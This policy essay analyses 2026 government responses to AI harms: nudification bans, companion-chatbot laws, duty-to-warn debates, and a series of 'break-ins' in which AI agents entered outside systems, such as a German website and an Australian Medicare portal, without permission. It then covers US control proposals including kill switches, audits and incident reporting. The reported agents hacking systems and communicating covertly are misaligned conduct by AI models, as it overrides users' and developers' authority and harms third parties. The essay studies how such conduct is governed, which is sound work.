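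EU lawmakers added a ban on nudification to a bill already before them, the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 mainly to simplify and postpone parts of the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*). It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. Providers need adequate safeguards against such uses, for example a way of detecting abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

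Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has hardly begun. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too little time to judge the law, but regulators may struggle to fine website operators who are anonymous or live outside Europe.

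The same amendment, which contained the EU's toughest response to an AI scandal, mostly relaxed AI regulation. It postponed duties for many high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is a reasonable ground for delay.

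The United States had acted earlier on sexual images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, of people without their consent, and gave platforms a year to start removing them within 48 hours of a complaint. Teenage victims campaigned for the bill, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. But in September 2026 the act's Senate sponsor, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, single-handedly blocked another Republican's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

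Laws on companion chatbots followed several deaths. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a character on Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide in April 2025. Their parents sued the companies and testified before the US Senate. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. It is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to any one suicide.

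State legislators acted before the courts had decided. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, and California's, which took effect in January 2026, both require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, he vetoed a stricter bill because he thought it might stop minors from using chatbots at all. In September 2026 he signed another law, known as Adam's Law, which requires parental controls and outside child safety audits (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

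In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, shot and killed eight people, most of them at a school. The *Wall Street Journal* then revealed that OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence. Some employees had wanted to tell the police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives, and the company lowered its threshold for contacting the police.

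People in Canada and the United States have since debated whether the law should require such warnings. American supporters can cite the 1976 *Tarasoff* case as a precedent, in which California's highest court ruled that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient threatens. But unlike a therapist, who knows each patient, an AI company has to search the conversations of millions of strangers.

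Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning an attack. A screening system catches 90 of them but also flags one in every 10,000 other users, or about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings would be right. Human reviewers could remove most of the errors, but the police would still question some people who had been writing fiction, and other users might stop confiding in a chatbot when they needed help. The numbers are invented, but a legislature could reasonably refuse a broad duty to warn because of errors like these and still require companies to report specific threats.

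### Break-ins by AI models

The break-ins of 2026 had no comparable victims. They were loss-of-control incidents, in which AI systems acted harmfully in ways their developers or users had not intended or allowed. In May, OpenAI models broke into a German website and used it as a message board for one another. In June, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The intrusion at Hugging Face followed in July. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered outside systems without permission. Meta and Google disclosed incidents of their own.

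Some of these incidents became public only months later. Reuters revealed the German incident in September, weeks after OpenAI officials learned of it (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*). The Australian government did not learn of the Medicare breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026).

Investigators identified AI as the cause more easily than some pessimists had expected, because the developers said so. The right remedy was less clear. Companies could fix a fault in how they had set up their tests by sealing the tests off from the internet, but if the fault lay in the models, the same behaviour could appear in ordinary use.

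### What the US government did

The first federal response came before the public knew of any of these break-ins. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that an earlier draft was partly a reaction to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release publicly. The administration thus seems to have acted in response to a developer's warning about what its model could do, rather than to an accident.

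After the Hugging Face intrusion, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

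None of the bills came close to passing. Trump called the concern about AI a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the next recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

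In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy proposed a kill switch that companies would control themselves. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Cruz was negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but by late September both said the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

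On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the board would set enforceable standards and get access to the most advanced models at least 45 days before release. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

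Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a vote if no senator objects. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much power and that Congress should not legislate hastily. His objection doesn't show how the other senators would have voted. The bill was so new that it had no number, and hurried laws have gone wrong before. But Congress was not choosing a more carefully prepared bill instead, because Cruz's own bill was stuck.

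That same day Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board of directors

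Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements. He also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The name change is purely symbolic, but the accord could still lead to legal requirements, because its text allows for turning the commitments into law later. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, American regulators similarly made the oil industry's own safety practice compulsory.

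Companies also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and then held back its newest one. But Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers had already sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, alleging that a coordinated slowdown broke competition law. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives companies that want to slow down together a reason to ask for a law.

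In October Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, adopted its charter. It has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Also in October, Democrats complained that a White House AI framework was still secret (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

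*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines for the accord that the White House published on 3 December. By the end of December, each company must form a safety team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it must have minimum internal standards and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

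### Stronger bills and a new Congress

The bills before Congress have become much stronger since September. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Bill | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for harm to outsiders |
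| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A company needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Most of its requirements would start 18 months after it passed, so even if the new Congress passed it on its first day in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028, but the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately.

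Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If they all voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

Some Republicans may be willing to regulate AI. Senator Josh Hawley wants mandatory testing, and Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee on energy and commerce, backed a kill switch in October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Democrats also have to agree among themselves, and some incoming committee chairs oppose a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees.

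### What is binding now

By early December 2026 no federal law set safety standards specifically for the most advanced AI models, but several other binding rules were in force:

| Measure | Main requirement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess serious risks and report serious incidents | Binding since August 2025 |
| EU nudification ban | Keep such systems off the market | Binding since December 2026 |
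| Take It Down Act | Do not publish intimate images without consent; platforms must remove them | Binding across the US |
| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans and report critical incidents | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York and California chatbot laws | Have a procedure for users at risk of suicide | Binding in those states |
| June order and September accord | Share models early; set up controls and audits | Voluntary |

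Existing American law may cover some break-ins too. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, law professor Paul Ohm said that people could sue developers under state injury law, and that the Federal Trade Commission could use its powers over unfair business practices. Criminal hacking laws fit less well because some require proof of intent, a requirement legislators wrote with human hackers in mind, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

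SB 53 and the EU rules for general-purpose models both came before the break-ins. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill and asked experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California now implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere.

Before the Medicare breach became public, Australia's government had already consulted on a 2024 proposal for ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. In December 2025 it decided to rely mainly on existing laws instead. After the breach, the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age reported that by November the government was considering tougher rules.

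### How far each response has got

The seven steps from event to lasting rule make these responses easier to compare, although none is old enough to have passed the last step.

| Response | Furthest step reached | Main obstacle now |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Carrying out the rule | Websites that ignore it |
| State chatbot laws | Carrying out the rule | Inspection, lawsuits and possible federal override |
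| Duty to warn after Tumbler Ridge | A proposal | Many false alarms for each real threat |
| US rules on loss of control | Proposals | Senate votes and the president |
| Australian rules after the Medicare breach | Proposals | The government has yet to settle on one |

The American response to the break-ins supports the pessimists' doubts that incidents lead to new laws. Congress passed nothing despite a series of incidents, dozens of bills, calls for regulation from industry leaders and division among companies. The opponents in Hurka's European gun debates were mainly political parties. Similarly, in Washington the president and Republican leaders opposed regulation even though several AI executives wanted it.

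The record supports the pessimists' other claims less well. People did notice the incidents and recognise AI as the cause. Most proposals also addressed the right problem, since they dealt with testing, shutdowns and control of the models. The December proposals were stronger than the September ones. This looks more like the pattern in which each further disaster makes a rule more likely than the one in which people get used to disasters.

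The visibility of victims only partly explains when governments acted. The deepfake bill was blocked even though it had many identifiable victims, and a bill on children's safety online has repeatedly stalled in Congress. Eight people were victims at Tumbler Ridge, but the only quick result was a voluntary change. California passed SB 53 without any victims to point to.

The remedies may explain some of the difference. Few people will defend an app that makes fake nude images of strangers, and banning it would have little effect on other businesses. Limits on the most advanced models would affect some of the richest companies in the world, and many Republicans think they would help China. When Trump asked in December 2025 for a federal law overriding state AI laws, he made an exception for child safety.

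### Other explanations for the action

Governments faced other pressures in 2026 besides the incidents. Within three weeks in September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about "gambling with our lives", the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and newspapers reported more break-ins. An election was also less than two months away. Nobody can tell from this sequence how much the incidents alone influenced governments.

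The July intrusion at Hugging Face led to a bill within weeks, but the White House moved from calling the danger a hoax to signing an accord only after the warnings and disclosures of September. Given this timing, the warnings probably had more influence than the incidents on when it acted. The incidents seem to have affected what it asked for, since the accord includes a commitment to stop models from hacking other systems. They also made the researchers' warnings easier to believe.

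Most Americans already supported AI rules before the break-ins. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The incidents therefore cannot have created this support, though they may have made people care more about the issue. In an exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined the two, so some of these voters may have been angry about electricity bills and had no view on the testing of AI models.

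States could pass laws without the president or 60 senators, and several governors and attorneys general were making AI a political cause. Florida went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. In November, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which argues that it is too early to give up on legislation.

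### Reporting incidents before they become disasters

Many of the new proposals would require companies to report incidents. This could fix two early steps in the chain, because investigators would get better evidence of the cause and officials would learn about near misses that companies might prefer to keep quiet.

Aviation shows how such a system can help. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, narrowly missed a mountain after misunderstanding an instruction. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear about it. Six weeks later the crew of TWA flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system, run by NASA, through which crews can report such mistakes with some protection from punishment.

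The AI proposals differ mainly in their deadlines and in what counts as an incident. Warner's bill would give companies 30 days in most cases to report an incident, so American officials would have learned of the Medicare breach by July or August if the company had recognised it promptly. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the law, sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. The Super Intelligence Force is building a system to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks, but has announced no legal duty to use it.

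A short deadline for reporting incidents is of little use if the law defines them too narrowly. As passed in 2025, SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. If a model broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody, the incident could fall outside that category, though it might fall under another if the model had also deceived its developer. Near misses like this are the most important incidents to record if the goal is prevention.

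Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the testing group Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that developers should preserve their agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning a model produces while working on a task. Without these records, investigators may know what an agent did but have much less idea why. He also recommended placing outside evaluators within companies, since a company can report only what it has noticed.

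Companies will probably admit more if competitors and journalists cannot read their reports, and publishing details of a break-in could help other hackers. But a secret report cannot draw public attention or show voters that a law is needed. California keeps the individual reports confidential and will publish anonymous yearly summaries starting in 2027.
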